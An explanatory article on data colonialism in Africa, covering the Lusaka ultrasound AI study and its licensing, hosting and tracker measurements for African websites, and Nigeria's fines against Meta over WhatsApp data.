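# Data colonialism in Africa: the transfer of African data to overseas computing centres, and whether it is a distinct harm

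## What is meant by data colonialism in Africa

Data colonialism is the claim that taking data from people continues, or repeats, the taking of land, resources and labour under colonial rule. Critics who apply the phrase to Africa usually mean that a foreign company, laboratory or government collects data from an African population, processes it in computing centres abroad and returns little to the people it describes. The practice itself is data extraction, which means collecting data from a population and moving it, or the control of it, to an outside party that gains from its use. The term "data colonialism" entered academic writing in the mid-2010s. Related terms include digital colonialism, algorithmic colonialism and digital extractivism. Writers who use these terms disagree about who the coloniser is, whether Africa's position is special and whether to take the word "colonialism" literally.

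### From a clinic in Lusaka to a licensed product

Between September 2018 and June 2021, the Fetal Age Machine Learning Initiative (FAMLI) recruited 4,695 pregnant volunteers in North Carolina and Zambia, according to *UNC landmark study paves the way for universal obstetric ultrasound*, from the Gillings public health school at the University of North Carolina (UNC). At one Zambian site, the Kamwala District Health Center in Lusaka, a free study scan showed one mother that she was carrying twins, according to UNC's *A new device for saving lives*. Besides the usual measurements, the volunteers had "blind sweeps", in which the operator passes the probe across the abdomen in a fixed pattern without looking for any particular part of the fetus. The researchers wanted to develop software that could date a pregnancy from the sweeps alone, because many clinics have no trained sonographer and midwives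 need the date to time tests and treatment.

Two groups in the United States built such software. A team drawn mainly from Google, with co-authors at UNC and the University of Zambia, trained a model to estimate gestational age in days from the sweep video. *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* (Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues, 2022) reports an average error of 3.8 days on sweeps by American sonographers, against 5.2 days for the standard measurements. On sweeps by Zambian novices with eight hours of training, the error was 4.4 days, against 4.8. The novices' sweeps were used to tune and test the model, but not to train it. Every participant gave written consent, and ethics boards at both universities approved the work. *Development of a Machine Learning Model for Sonographic Assessment of Gestational Age* describes three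 more Google models, trained and evaluated on the cohort scanned in Chapel Hill and Lusaka.

UNC licensed its version to Butterfly Network, a Massachusetts maker of handheld ultrasound probes, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in March 2026. UNC School of Medicine's *UNC innovation in AI enabled ultrasound receives FDA clearance* (2026) reports that the technology is in research use in 12 countries. Clinicians in Malawi and Uganda were using the app while the FDA application was still pending, as AuntMinnie's *Butterfly releases AI-based gestational age POCUS app* reported. Code and models trained on FAMLI data also went to partners of the Gates Foundation, which funded the research, according to Global Health Labs (2025), the non-profit health technology developer that shared them. Those partners are to adapt the models to their own devices and seek regulatory approval.

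Lusaka has also got something back through a pilot programme which, since 2024, has been bringing the Butterfly probe and software into six antenatal clinics in Lusaka Province, in partnership with the Zambian Ministry of Health. The programme pays for probes, training, technical support and mobile data, and nurses and midwives do most of the scanning. In *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound*, Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues (2026) set out how they will judge whether staff and patients accept the tool and whether clinics can fit it into their work. A pilot in six clinics cannot show whether Zambia could keep such a service going without outside money.

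### Where the data goes, and what the law asks

Personal data is information about a person who can be identified from it, either directly or in combination with other information, such as a name on an antenatal card, a phone number, or a scan filed under a patient number. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power, cooling and network links they need. Cloud computing means renting these computers over the internet, so that a clinic can keep its records on machines it does not own, possibly in another country.

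Training an AI system means running a program over many examples (here, ultrasound videos paired with a known stage of pregnancy) and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the right answers. Running the system means giving the finished model a new case. Either step can send data abroad without the other doing so. Google's model runs on an Android phone in under three seconds with no connection, so a new patient's scan can stay in the clinic. Penda Health, a Nairobi network of 16 clinics with more than 1,000 patient visits a day, has kept its records in a cloud-hosted system since 2017 and later added a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to comment on clinicians' notes, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Each time a clinician uses a tool like this, details of the visit go to whichever machine runs the model.

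Data-protection law is the main body of rules for all this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the usual model. Coleman (2019), in *Digital Colonialism*, found the same themes in the African statutes of the time, among them notice, consent, security, correction of errors, limits on how long an organisation may keep data, and registration with a regulator. The core comes down to a few requirements:

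- **Lawful basis.** Whoever handles personal data needs a reason that the law recognises, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal duty or a task in the public interest.
- **Consent.** Where consent is the basis, it must be informed, specific and freely given, and the person must be able to withdraw it.
- **Purpose limits.** An organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not turn it to an incompatible one. Using data for a purpose other than the original one is secondary use, and many laws leave extra room for it in research.
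- **Cross-border transfer.** Sending personal data to another country, or opening it to access from there, usually requires comparable legal protection at the other end, a binding contract with the recipient, or a specific exception such as the person's explicit consent.

These protections apply to individuals. If nobody can realistically trace a set of scans back to the women in it, most of the rules no longer apply, and they may not cover a model trained on the scans at all. In the Lusaka case, written consent provided a basis for the research. How far consent to a study extends to a company's later product depends on how the form describes the purpose of the data's use.

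Two further ideas, benefit-sharing and data sovereignty, lie largely outside this body of law. Benefit-sharing means returning part of the gains from data or samples to the people or country that supplied them, such as a share of royalties, free access to the resulting test, or training for local scientists. Data sovereignty is the power of a state or community to decide how others access, use, keep and reuse data about it. Governments sometimes pursue sovereignty through data localisation, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. Localisation does not guarantee sovereignty, since a foreign company may own the local data centre and write the contract for its use.

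### The history of the idea

The early academic version of the idea had little to do with Africa. Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016), in *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession*, started from the geographer David Harvey's reworking of Marx. Harvey holds that capitalism renews itself by repeatedly seizing assets from outside the market at little or no cost. Thatcher and his co-authors saw this in the licence agreements that people accept, mostly unread, when they install an app. One user's photograph of a meal is worth almost nothing until a firm links it to the user's past behaviour, friends and movements, and to the same records for millions of others, which only the firm can do. On this account, firms colonise everyday life. Thatcher and his co-authors offered "colonialism" as a metaphor, chosen to displace the cheerful image of the internet as an open frontier, and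 acknowledged that they wrote from a Western perspective about Silicon Valley and its imitators.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use "data colonialism" literally. They developed their theory in *Data colonialism* (2018) and then in a book, and the *Preface for The Costs of Connection* states that there is "nothing metaphorical" about it. They concede that historical colonialism differed in methods, intensity and scale, but they argue that its function is the same, which is to acquire resources on a huge scale from which others can extract economic value. *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) centres on "data relations", the dealings between people and institutions that make data available to be turned into profit. Couldry and Mejias expect these to become as ordinary as the relation between worker and employer. A simple example would be a courier who can get work only through an app that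 logs every movement.

Couldry and Mejias credit the GDPR with challenging the assumption that collecting personal data is simply what companies do. They doubt that it can do much more, because it relies on individual consent, and no individual can foresee what a company will infer by combining many datasets. They overstate the role of consent, which is only one of the GDPR's six lawful bases for processing personal data. This does little to weaken their argument, though, because the other bases often let a company process data without asking.

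Coleman, then a law student at the University of Michigan, applied the argument to Africa. Coleman compares the conduct of Western technology companies there to the Scramble for Africa of the late nineteenth century, and in particular to that of the chartered companies, private firms that governed territory for profit and acquired more than three-quarters of Britain's possessions south of the Sahara. Colonial powers built railways to carry raw materials to the coast and often refused to process them locally. Coleman sees the same pattern in the networks and services that Western technology companies build to harvest user data. The main example is Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave people without a data plan free access to a small selection of websites and routed their clicks through Facebook's servers.

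Coleman argues that stronger data-protection law would not stop this. Rich companies can absorb fines, even the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Privacy statutes do not stop one firm from amassing too much data by buying its rivals, and consent means little when users have no comparable alternative. Coleman treats Google's scanning of millions of copyrighted books as a plain violation that the company could afford, but the courts found the scanning lawful. The collapse of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data without users' knowledge, is better evidence, because its parent company filed for bankruptcy before it could stand trial in Britain.

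The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, in a 2020 essay carried by the Kenyan publication The Elephant, shifted attention from data as a commodity to control over knowledge. Birhane argues that corporate technology monopolies now lead colonialism, as governments once did. When Facebook announced in 2016 that it would map the population of most of Africa from satellite images, Birhane's objection was mainly that the company had given itself authority over what counts as knowledge of the continent's people, and less that it had exposed anyone's secrets. Birhane also cites Branch and Tala, two prominent lending apps in Kenya with headquarters in California. Birhane does not reject AI, or foreign AI as such, and accepts that good data could improve African health care and schooling.

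Iyer, Achieng and colleagues (2021) take a broader view still in *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams*, written for Pollicy, a civic technology organisation in Uganda. They list nine forms of digital extractivism: data extraction, digital labour, tax avoidance and other illicit financial flows, mining, infrastructure monopolies, digital lending, biased venture funding, testing unfinished technology on vulnerable people, and poor moderation of online platforms. Lending apps, for instance, copy a borrower's contacts, call logs and text messages to assess credit, and some lenders then contact friends and relatives to shame people who fall behind. Iyer and colleagues cite a Kenyan finding that none of seven major apps complied with the country's data-protection law.

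Neema Iyer of Stanford HAI and her co-authors argue that the coloniser is no longer only Western. They discuss Chinese builders of networks and surveillance systems, and say that African firms copy the same practices. One of their examples, the Ugandan motorcycle-taxi app SafeBoda, is weak because the regulator eventually cleared the company, which had come under official scrutiny for passing user data to an American analytics company without consent. In an interview, Iyer (2022) gave a simpler test of what is colonial about these practices, saying that African data enriches foreign corporations without an equivalent return.

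These accounts would classify the Lusaka scans differently. For Couldry and Mejias, volunteers in Chapel Hill and Lusaka stand in much the same data relation, because both supplied raw material for a commercial product. They see the coloniser as a whole economic sector, which includes Alibaba and Tencent as well as Amazon and Google and operates in many places besides Africa. Coleman treats Africa's poor infrastructure, weak competition and history of plunder as essential, which sets Lusaka apart from Chapel Hill. But the definition Coleman adopts concerns communication networks that Western technology companies own, and a clinical study with signed consent forms does not fit it well. Birhane would presumably ask who decided that pregnancy dating was the problem to solve. The result of Iyer's test would depend entirely on how much the free scans and the pilot are worth compared with the licence.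 The narrower accounts are more useful for African cases because they at least provide criteria for distinguishing Lusaka from Chapel Hill. Whether any of these accounts justifies the word "colonial" is in dispute.

Data extraction takes information about people, while data labelling and content moderation use the paid labour of workers who tag images or screen posts for AI developers and platforms. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) traced this work to 43 African countries and 17 major firms serving mostly North American and European clients. The main problems with the work are pay, contracts and psychological strain.

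### Harm, wrong and three questions

A harm leaves someone worse off relative to some baseline. If a lender texts a trader's customers about her unpaid loan and they stop buying from her, the lender has harmed her. A wrong violates someone's claim, whether or not it leaves them worse off. If a clinic gives a patient's file to a company without permission and the company deletes it unread, the patient is no worse off, but the clinic has still wronged him. A collective harm falls on a group as a whole and need not injure any identifiable member. If a health ministry signs away exclusive rights to the country's only large set of tuberculosis scans, and no patient's treatment changes, the country has still lost its best means of bargaining for a cheap diagnostic tool.

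Whether a study harms its participants depends largely on what it is compared with. A woman in Lusaka who had a free scan is better off than if the study had never taken place, but she may be worse off than if Zambia had negotiated a share of the licence income for its clinics. People who call such a study generous and people who call it extractive can therefore agree on all the facts and disagree only about which comparison to make.

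Three questions bring out the facts on which these judgements depend:

1. Did anyone breach the privacy or data-protection rights of the individuals whom the data describes?
2. What came back to the people the data came from, whether as care, money, skills or products they can use?
3. Who set the terms, meaning who chose the purpose, held the data and decided who else could profit from it?

There was no evident breach in how the scans were collected, since the volunteers gave written consent and the study had two ethics approvals. The volunteers received free ultrasounds, and six clinics are trialling the finished tool. The evidence on the terms is mixed. The University of Zambia's ethics committee could have refused the study, and Zambian clinicians helped write the papers, but the University of North Carolina licensed the invention and an American company sells it.

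## Where African websites and government services are hosted

Data from a website visit moves automatically, unlike the Lusaka scans, which moved under consent forms and a licence. When someone in Lagos opens a ministry's home page, the browser looks up the numerical address (IP address) of the machine that serves the page and sends it a request, which includes the visitor's own IP address. Code in the page may then make the browser send similar requests to other machines for a font, a video, an advertisement or a visitor count. Outsiders can observe which machines the browser contacts, and researchers have used this to measure how far African websites and government services depend on foreign companies. Most of the results do not measure data extraction, though they can easily be read that way.

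### How researchers trace a page

Studies of where websites are hosted start with a list of sites. Several use the Chrome User Experience Report, which ranks the most popular sites in each country using data from Chrome users who share their browsing history. The report is less representative of countries where fewer people use Chrome. Global rankings are worse for this purpose because they omit many sites that are popular nationally. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the 50 most popular sites in each of 19 EU countries with the top 50 of a global ranking. On average, only 36% of the national sites appeared in the global list.

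It is also hard to tell which sites belong to a country. Country endings such as .ng or .ke are a rough guide, because some registrars sell them to anyone. *A First Look at Third-Party Service Dependencies of Web Services in Africa*, an undated manuscript from 2022 or later, gives the example of parse.ly, which has Libya's ending but does not serve Libyans. Government sites need a separate search. In *Of Choices and Control*, a study led from Northwestern University in the United States, Kumar, Carisimo and colleagues (2024) searched official directories for national ministries, agencies and majority state-owned companies, then followed links up to seven levels into each site.

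Next, software loads each page from a vantage point, a computer that is in the country or appears to be. Many researchers use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a machine elsewhere, or rent a cloud computer in the right city. Websites can often detect both. Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026), in *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, used physical machines on local networks in Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and found that sites treat VPN and cloud visitors quite differently from people on home connections. Most of the African figures come from VPN or cloud connections, so they may not match what African users receive.

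The software then looks up each site's IP address, and the researchers try to work out where the machine is. Commercial databases match addresses to places, but some of the matches are badly wrong. The database used in *WhoTracks .Me* (2018), an early study of online tracking, placed every Google address in the United States, although Google has servers around the world. Anycast also makes servers harder to locate, because machines in several places share one address and the network sends each visitor to one of them, usually one nearby.

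Kumar and colleagues checked the databases by sending short test signals from devices inside a country and timing the replies. They counted a server as being in that country if it replied within a time limit based on the road distance between the country's two most distant cities. They used this and other checks to confirm the locations of 3,769 of 3,853 ordinary addresses, and dropped the rest. They also dropped 72 of the 433 anycast addresses because the replies were too slow. Distant servers reply more slowly, so leaving these out probably understates foreign hosting a little.

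To find the owner, researchers look up the address's network in public registration records. These records identify only the last company to handle a site's traffic before it reaches the visitor. Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic between many websites and their visitors to speed up delivery and block attacks, appears as the host even if a site's files are on a machine in Nairobi.

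Finally, the researchers check every outside address the page contacts against the lists ad blockers use to recognise trackers (services that record what people do online, often across many sites). These lists miss some trackers, especially regional ones. Finding out who owns a tracker is harder still. Singh, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *The Empire Strikes Back (at Your Privacy)*, found 1,098 tracker domains on government websites and could link only 365 to a parent organisation.

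### Insularity

Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, measured hosting in 150 countries in May 2023. One of their measures is insularity, the share of a country's most visited websites whose hosting provider has its headquarters in that country:

*insularity = sites whose provider has its headquarters in the country ÷ all sites examined*

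One study examined the 10,000 most popular sites in each country and measured insularity, the share of those sites hosted by local companies. Insularity averaged 3% in Africa, or about 300 sites per country, compared with 92.1% in the United States, 64.8% in Iran and 54.5% in Czechia.

Insularity depends on the nationality of hosting companies, not where their machines are. If 1,000 popular South African sites moved from an Amazon data centre in Virginia to one in Cape Town, South Africa's insularity would stay the same. If a Kenyan provider rented machines in Frankfurt, its sites would still count as Kenyan. Each site counts once, regardless of how many visitors it has. Low insularity is also common outside Africa, since American providers hosted the largest share of popular sites in all but five of the 150 countries.

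Akiwate and colleagues also found that servers in North America and Europe delivered most of the sites popular in African countries. They measured from a single university network, which may have inflated this result, because a provider with machines on several continents may answer from the one nearest the researchers. They add that it is unclear whether this is because Africans mostly visit American and European sites or because African sites use American and European hosts. The difference matters for the extraction argument, because a Nigerian clinic or shop hosting its own site abroad is a different case from a Nigerian reading a British newspaper hosted in Britain.

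*A First Look at Third-Party Service Dependencies of Web Services in Africa* covers the most popular sites in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. It gives separate counts of the sites aimed mainly at the country's own users and the sites on servers in the country. A site counts as locally aimed if its address ends in an African country code or contains "Africa" or an African country's name, or if the site shows a local phone number. The last column below is an upper limit because it assumes that every site on a local server is also locally aimed.

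| Country | Popular sites | Aimed mainly at local users | On servers in the country | Locally aimed sites on local servers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 8,433 | 1,486 | 274 | 18% |
| Nigeria | 8,440 | 1,675 | 77 | 5% |
| Rwanda | 7,867 | 698 | 208 | 30% |
| South Africa | 8,434 | 3,000 | 1,558 | 52% |

Nigeria's low insularity is due in large part to Nigerians using foreign sites, since about four in five of the sites popular there are not aimed mainly at Nigerians. But at least 95% of the sites that are aimed at Nigerians also appear to be hosted abroad. The true figure may be lower, because the manuscript relies on location databases without timing checks, and these databases can wrongly place a local copy of a site in the provider's home country. South Africa looks very different from Nigeria, so a single average for the continent could be misleading.

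### Government sites

Government sites avoid this ambiguity, because a ministry's site belongs to its country whoever hosts it. Kumar and colleagues collected 1,033,743 URLs, each the address of a page, image or other file, from government sites in 61 countries. Servers inside the government's own country delivered 87% of them overall. Foreign servers delivered 48% in sub-Saharan Africa, 26% in the Middle East and North Africa, and 15% in Europe and Central Asia.

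The sub-Saharan figure comes from only two countries, Nigeria and South Africa. The researchers chose countries partly by whether they could find a commercial VPN service there, which ruled out many of the poorest. The missing countries probably have fewer local hosting companies than South Africa, so the true regional figure could well be higher than 48%, but that is a guess. The governments of Nigeria and South Africa served only about 1% of URLs from their own networks, compared with 80% in South Asia. Local companies served 46%, and global companies such as Cloudflare, Microsoft and Amazon served 39%.

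In North Africa, Morocco served 48% of its government URLs from abroad, Egypt 21% and Algeria 19%. *Who Hosts the Government?*, an Internet Society summary by the same research group, reports that about a third of Morocco's government URLs were in France and attributes this to historical ties. Morocco was a French protectorate until 1956. Akiwate and colleagues found a similar pattern in former French colonies, where French providers hosted 21% of popular sites in Burkina Faso and 18% in both Côte d'Ivoire and Mali.

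These links are the closest thing in the hosting data to a direct colonial inheritance, but a shared language could produce much the same result. Iranian providers host more than 20% of the sites popular in Afghanistan, where nearly a third of popular sites are in Persian, and Czech providers host 26% of those popular in Slovakia. In ten independent African states, including Senegal, Cameroon and Algeria, more of the popular sites end in .fr than in the country's own domain, which suggests that many of the French-hosted sites are simply French sites. The shared language is itself a result of French rule, but people reading French websites is different from France taking their data. Language is a weaker explanation for the hosting of Morocco's government pages, because those are Moroccan by definition.

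### The comparison with Europe

The European Commission issues an adequacy decision when it finds that a country outside the EU meets the GDPR's standard for receiving personal data. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues loaded popular sites from more than 1,000 networks in 19 EU countries in August and September 2022. On average, 2.3% of the servers that answered were in countries without an adequacy decision, and the share among known trackers was 1.4%. The United States counted as one of those countries at the time. Adequacy has covered American companies that join a transfer framework since July 2023, so a repeat of the study would probably find a lower share. The study's list of adequate countries includes no African country.

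This 2.3% can't be compared with Africa's 3% insularity, because the European figure counts foreign machines and the African figure counts domestic companies. A German site that Cloudflare delivers from Frankfurt is local in the first study and foreign in the second. The 2.3% also isn't evidence that the law keeps European data in Europe, since Gamero-Garrido and colleagues think that internet companies place their machines near their users anyway, for technical reasons, and comply with the law by default. Africa has fewer machines nearby, so the same practice sends more African traffic abroad.

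The study of government sites allows a fairer comparison because it uses one method everywhere. Of the URLs that governments in Europe and Central Asia hosted abroad, 95% were on servers within the region. In sub-Saharan Africa the figure was 3%, all on servers in South Africa, and in the Middle East and North Africa it was zero. African governments that host abroad therefore usually rely on another continent, while European ones usually rely on a neighbouring country with similar laws.

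### Trackers on African pages

Counts of where African websites are hosted are now a few years old, and the newest work mostly concerns trackers. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded popular sites in ten countries from a rented computer in each, including one in Johannesburg, and observed each site for 60 seconds without accepting cookies. More than 90% of the 525 most popular South African sites contacted at least one tracker, compared with 44.6% of the German ones. South Africa's regulator calls for prior consent to tracking cookies, so some of these contacts were probably unlawful. But Yu and colleagues did not establish what the trackers did with the data, and a tracker may discard data from people who have not consented. They found no major enforcement actions in South Africa.

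The same study compared 525 globally popular sites across all ten countries. The sites contacted an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from the EU countries and 9.7 when visited from the others. Since the sites were the same, their owners evidently can track less, and do so where they are under pressure from the law and its enforcement.

Chouaki and colleagues visited 10,000 globally popular sites from five countries and found that, between any two countries, only 38–50% of sites loaded the same trackers. A technique that identifies visitors through WebRTC, the browser function for video calls, was 11 to 15 times as common for visitors in Algeria or the United Arab Emirates as for those in Germany or the United States. It works without cookies, so clearing them does not stop it.

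Singh and colleagues looked for trackers on the home pages of about 16,500 government sites in 61 countries, using copies from 1996 to 2025 in the Internet Archive, a public store of old web pages. The share with a third-party tracker, meaning one that another organisation operates, reached 48% in 2025. Google and Meta dominate. The five African countries in the study followed similar paths until about 2018, after which Egypt, Morocco and South Africa rose above Nigeria and Algeria. In 2014, only four of 114 archived Nigerian government sites had any tracker. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers checked only home pages and the filter lists used to identify trackers are incomplete. *State of Security and Privacy Practices of Top Websites* (2021), an older study of popular sites in the East African Community, also found that a few large corporations were behind most of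 the third-party activity.

### From "hosted abroad" to "extracted"

Data extraction requires an outside party that gains from using the data, whereas a hosting company normally earns its money from a fee. If Morocco's health ministry pays a French company to store its press releases and clinic opening hours, the company holds copies of public pages and a log of the IP addresses that requested them. The ministry's decision may be unwise, but France has not extracted Moroccan data in any useful sense unless someone exploits the logs or the site also collects personal records.

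Governments have ordinary reasons to use outside hosts, including expertise, security, cost and the ability to handle surges in demand, according to the Internet Society summary. Reliability is another reason. In July 2022 Afrihost, one of South Africa's main hosting companies, was down for 30 hours after power cuts led to a cooling failure at a data centre. Rich countries also use outside hosts. Global companies deliver 79% of the data from Canadian government sites, and New Zealand serves about 40% of its government URLs from Australia. But a Canadian ministry could probably move its site to a good domestic host quickly, while a ministry in a country with few providers may not have that option.

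That lack of alternatives is mainly a weakness in resilience and control. *A First Look at Third-Party Service Dependencies of Web Services in Africa* found that 93% of the popular sites it examined relied on an outside company, with no backup, for at least one of three services: looking up the site's address, delivering its content or certifying its identity. The three largest providers could disrupt up to 60% of the sites. An outage or a foreign sanction could therefore take many African sites offline at once. However, a company can provide any of these services without profiting from visitors' data.

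Local hosting does not guarantee control either. In 2025, Kumar traced the network routes to government sites in 58 countries for *The Digital Roads to Government Services*. In sub-Saharan Africa, traffic to locally hosted sites often passed through other jurisdictions, usually in Europe or East Asia. Encryption protects the contents in transit, but not every government site uses it.

Trackers fit the definition of extraction much better. Visitors to a ministry's page supply information that Google or Meta can use for its own business, and citizens who need a passport cannot choose a competing ministry. A data-localisation law that moved the page back to a server in Abuja would not remove the tracker. Site owners do get free visitor statistics or a share of advertising revenue in return, and readers get free content. But visitors have little say, because officials or site owners choose to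 install the tracker and the tracking company writes the terms of service. Trackers are at least as common on government sites in Singapore and Australia, where 95.5% and 89% of sites had one in 2025, so tracking alone does not set Africa apart.

The studies also leave out the data that matters most. They count sites, URLs, servers and contacts, and cover only the public pages of government services, not the tax accounts, benefit claims and medical files behind a login. The closest evidence is an earlier study of government websites in five English-speaking West African countries, which the 2021 East African study cites. It found that four of the five had citizens' personal data processed abroad, but it does not show how many records were involved or what the processors did with them. Many international studies have no African vantage point. *RegTrack* (2026), for instance, maps cross-border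 tracking from eight places in Europe, North America and Asia.

None of these studies measures the volume or value of the personal data that leaves Africa. A URL count gives a ministry's logo the same weight as a page where people enter their identity numbers. Counting every byte would not help much either, since a video takes up far more space than a medical record and may reveal nothing about anyone. Measuring the flow of personal data would require access to the internal records of governments, hosts and tracking companies, and estimating its value would also require knowing what each company earned from it.

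## Meta and the personal data of Nigerian users

Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, runs many of the trackers on African government websites, but it learns far more from its own apps. More than 50 million people in Nigeria use WhatsApp, according to DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024). Since 2024, two Nigerian regulators have penalised Meta over its users' data, and private claimants have taken it to court. These cases have produced an unusually detailed record of how a foreign company sets terms for African users and what happens when a government objects.

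### What Meta collects and how it earns money

WhatsApp encrypts private messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. But it collects a user's phone number, device and IP address, how often they use the app, and which businesses they deal with on it. If the user shares their address book, WhatsApp also receives the numbers of people who may never have joined. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta can see what people post, whom they follow and what they stop to watch, and its trackers record visits to other websites.

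Meta uses this information to predict who will respond to an advertisement, and does not normally sell it. A Lagos shoe shop might bid to reach young women in the city who have recently looked at shoes. Meta picks the users and keeps the payment. It also charges businesses to message customers on WhatsApp. In June 2023 Meta told Nigerian investigators that it gathered data in Nigeria and stored it in the United States, the European Union and Singapore.

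### The WhatsApp investigation

In January 2021 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy, partly about how companies could use the service and with whom they could share data. It told users around the world to accept the policy by 8 February to keep using the app, then moved the date to 15 May after an outcry. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) began investigating in May, working with the country's data-protection authority.

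The FCCPC's *Investigative Report* (2023) describes what happened to Nigerians who did not accept WhatsApp's updated privacy policy. WhatsApp showed them a pop-up with an "update" button and a back arrow. The pop-up appeared more and more often, and eventually the arrow disappeared. Some users could no longer read or answer messages properly. WhatsApp had by then dropped its threat to cut off service immediately, but the investigators concluded that this gradual pressure had deprived people of a free choice.

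Meta's lawyers replied in July 2021 that the commission had misunderstood the policy. In October they disputed its definition of the market, denied that WhatsApp was dominant and questioned whether anyone had suffered harm. The commission met Meta in March 2022 and ordered an independent market study in May 2023. In April 2024 Meta offered remedies, which the commission rejected as inadequate, according to a timeline in BusinessDay.

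On 19 July 2024 the commission announced a $220 million fine against Meta. It found, among other things, that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without authorisation, abused a dominant position and treated Nigerian users worse than users elsewhere. According to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection and consumer rights*, the commission also accused Meta of failing to file a required data-protection audit for two years. Tech Policy Press' *What Nigeria's Challenge to WhatsApp's Data Policy Means for Global Majority Countries* calls the fine the largest that any authority outside the United States or Europe has imposed on a major Western platform. India fined Meta $25.4 million over WhatsApp data later that year.

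The commission also ordered Meta to stop passing WhatsApp data to Facebook and other companies without informed consent, and to restore an opt-in choice from 2016, according to George Etomi & Partners' *The Cost Of Consent A Turning Point For Privacy In Nigeria* (2025), a law firm's summary. Meta could no longer rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company process data without consent unless the individual's interests override its own.

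Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal, which ruled on 25 April 2025. According to FCCPC (2025), the tribunal upheld the penalty, added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation and set aside the commission's Order 7 because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. It found that the commission had given Meta a fair hearing and had the power to act on data protection.

WhatsApp then said it might have to leave Nigeria. The FCCPC's *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025) called this an attempt to turn the public against the ruling, and pointed out that Meta had paid larger sums in Texas and Europe without threatening to leave. The 60-day deadline for payment passed in June 2025. Two months later, Meta's services were still running in Nigeria and neither side would say whether Meta had paid, according to Techpoint Africa (2025). In September 2026, Africa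 Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the commission.

### Unequal terms under similar laws

The finding on discrimination is the most important for the argument about data colonialism. The investigators held that Nigeria's 2019 data-protection regulation gave users protection similar to that of the GDPR, yet Meta had adopted different policies in Nigeria and Europe. The 2021 policy had one version for the "European Region" and another for the rest of the world. WhatsApp assured Europeans at the time, but not Nigerians, that Facebook would not use their WhatsApp data to improve its products or advertisements.

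The complaint about unequal terms is separate from the one about consent, and a clearer pop-up could not resolve it. Even if every Nigerian user had read the policy and willingly pressed "update", they would still have accepted worse terms than Germans for the same app, although the two countries' data protection laws have much the same content.

The complaint is also about market power, because the policy worked only if people had nowhere else to go. A trader in Kano whose suppliers and customers are all on WhatsApp gains little by moving to Signal alone. According to Bizcommunity, the commission found that these network effects locked users in. *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, highlights the commission's decision to treat a data-protection breach as an abuse of dominance, and to enforce consumer, competition and data-protection law together.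 European authorities mostly applied these laws to the same conduct separately. However, Germany's competition office made a similar abuse-of-dominance argument against Facebook in 2019, and the EU's highest court accepted in 2023 that a competition authority may take GDPR breaches into account.

The finding fits a colonial pattern less well than it first appears, because WhatsApp users in the United States also received the rest-of-the-world version. Meta did not reserve the weaker terms for Africans or for poor countries. Enforcement is a better explanation, since European regulators had spent years forcing concessions out of Meta. The same websites also contact fewer trackers when someone visits from the EU. Nigeria's complaint is that it had passed a comparable law and still got the terms of countries without one. This is a serious grievance, and it would apply equally to Brazil, which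 also has a data-protection law close to the GDPR.

### Meta's defence

Meta has disputed almost every part of the case, including the findings on dominance and harm. On appeal, it also argued that it had been given no hearing on how the commission calculated the penalty, and that asking for consent to each item of data would be impossible and costly (Onyekachi, 2025, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*). The objection about the penalty is reasonable in principle, since a company should be able to contest how a fine as large as $220 million was calculated, but the tribunal found no breach of due process. The argument about cost is weaker, because the commission had asked for an opt-in screen covering the sharing of additional data with other companies, and Meta has built consent screens of that kind for Europe.

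### The data-protection commission's case

The NDPC, which had helped to investigate WhatsApp, opened a separate inquiry into Meta in September 2023. It concerned behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements based on a person's online activity, and the data of more than 60 million Nigerians. On 18 February 2025 the commission ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million and to get express consent for such advertising. It also ordered Meta to stop collecting data about non-users and sending data abroad without approval. Another order required Meta to give Nigerian users and businesses opportunities similar to those of their counterparts in Europe and the United States.

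Meta went to the Federal High Court in Abuja, arguing that the commission had denied it a fair hearing. The two sides settled on 30 October 2025, and the court adopted their agreement four days later. The terms stayed private until 2026, when the newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies. *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026), the newspaper's account, compares the agreement with the original orders. The commission set the orders aside. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but promised to comply with its existing legal duties and to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards. The agreement omitted the orders' provisions on non-users and equal opportunities.

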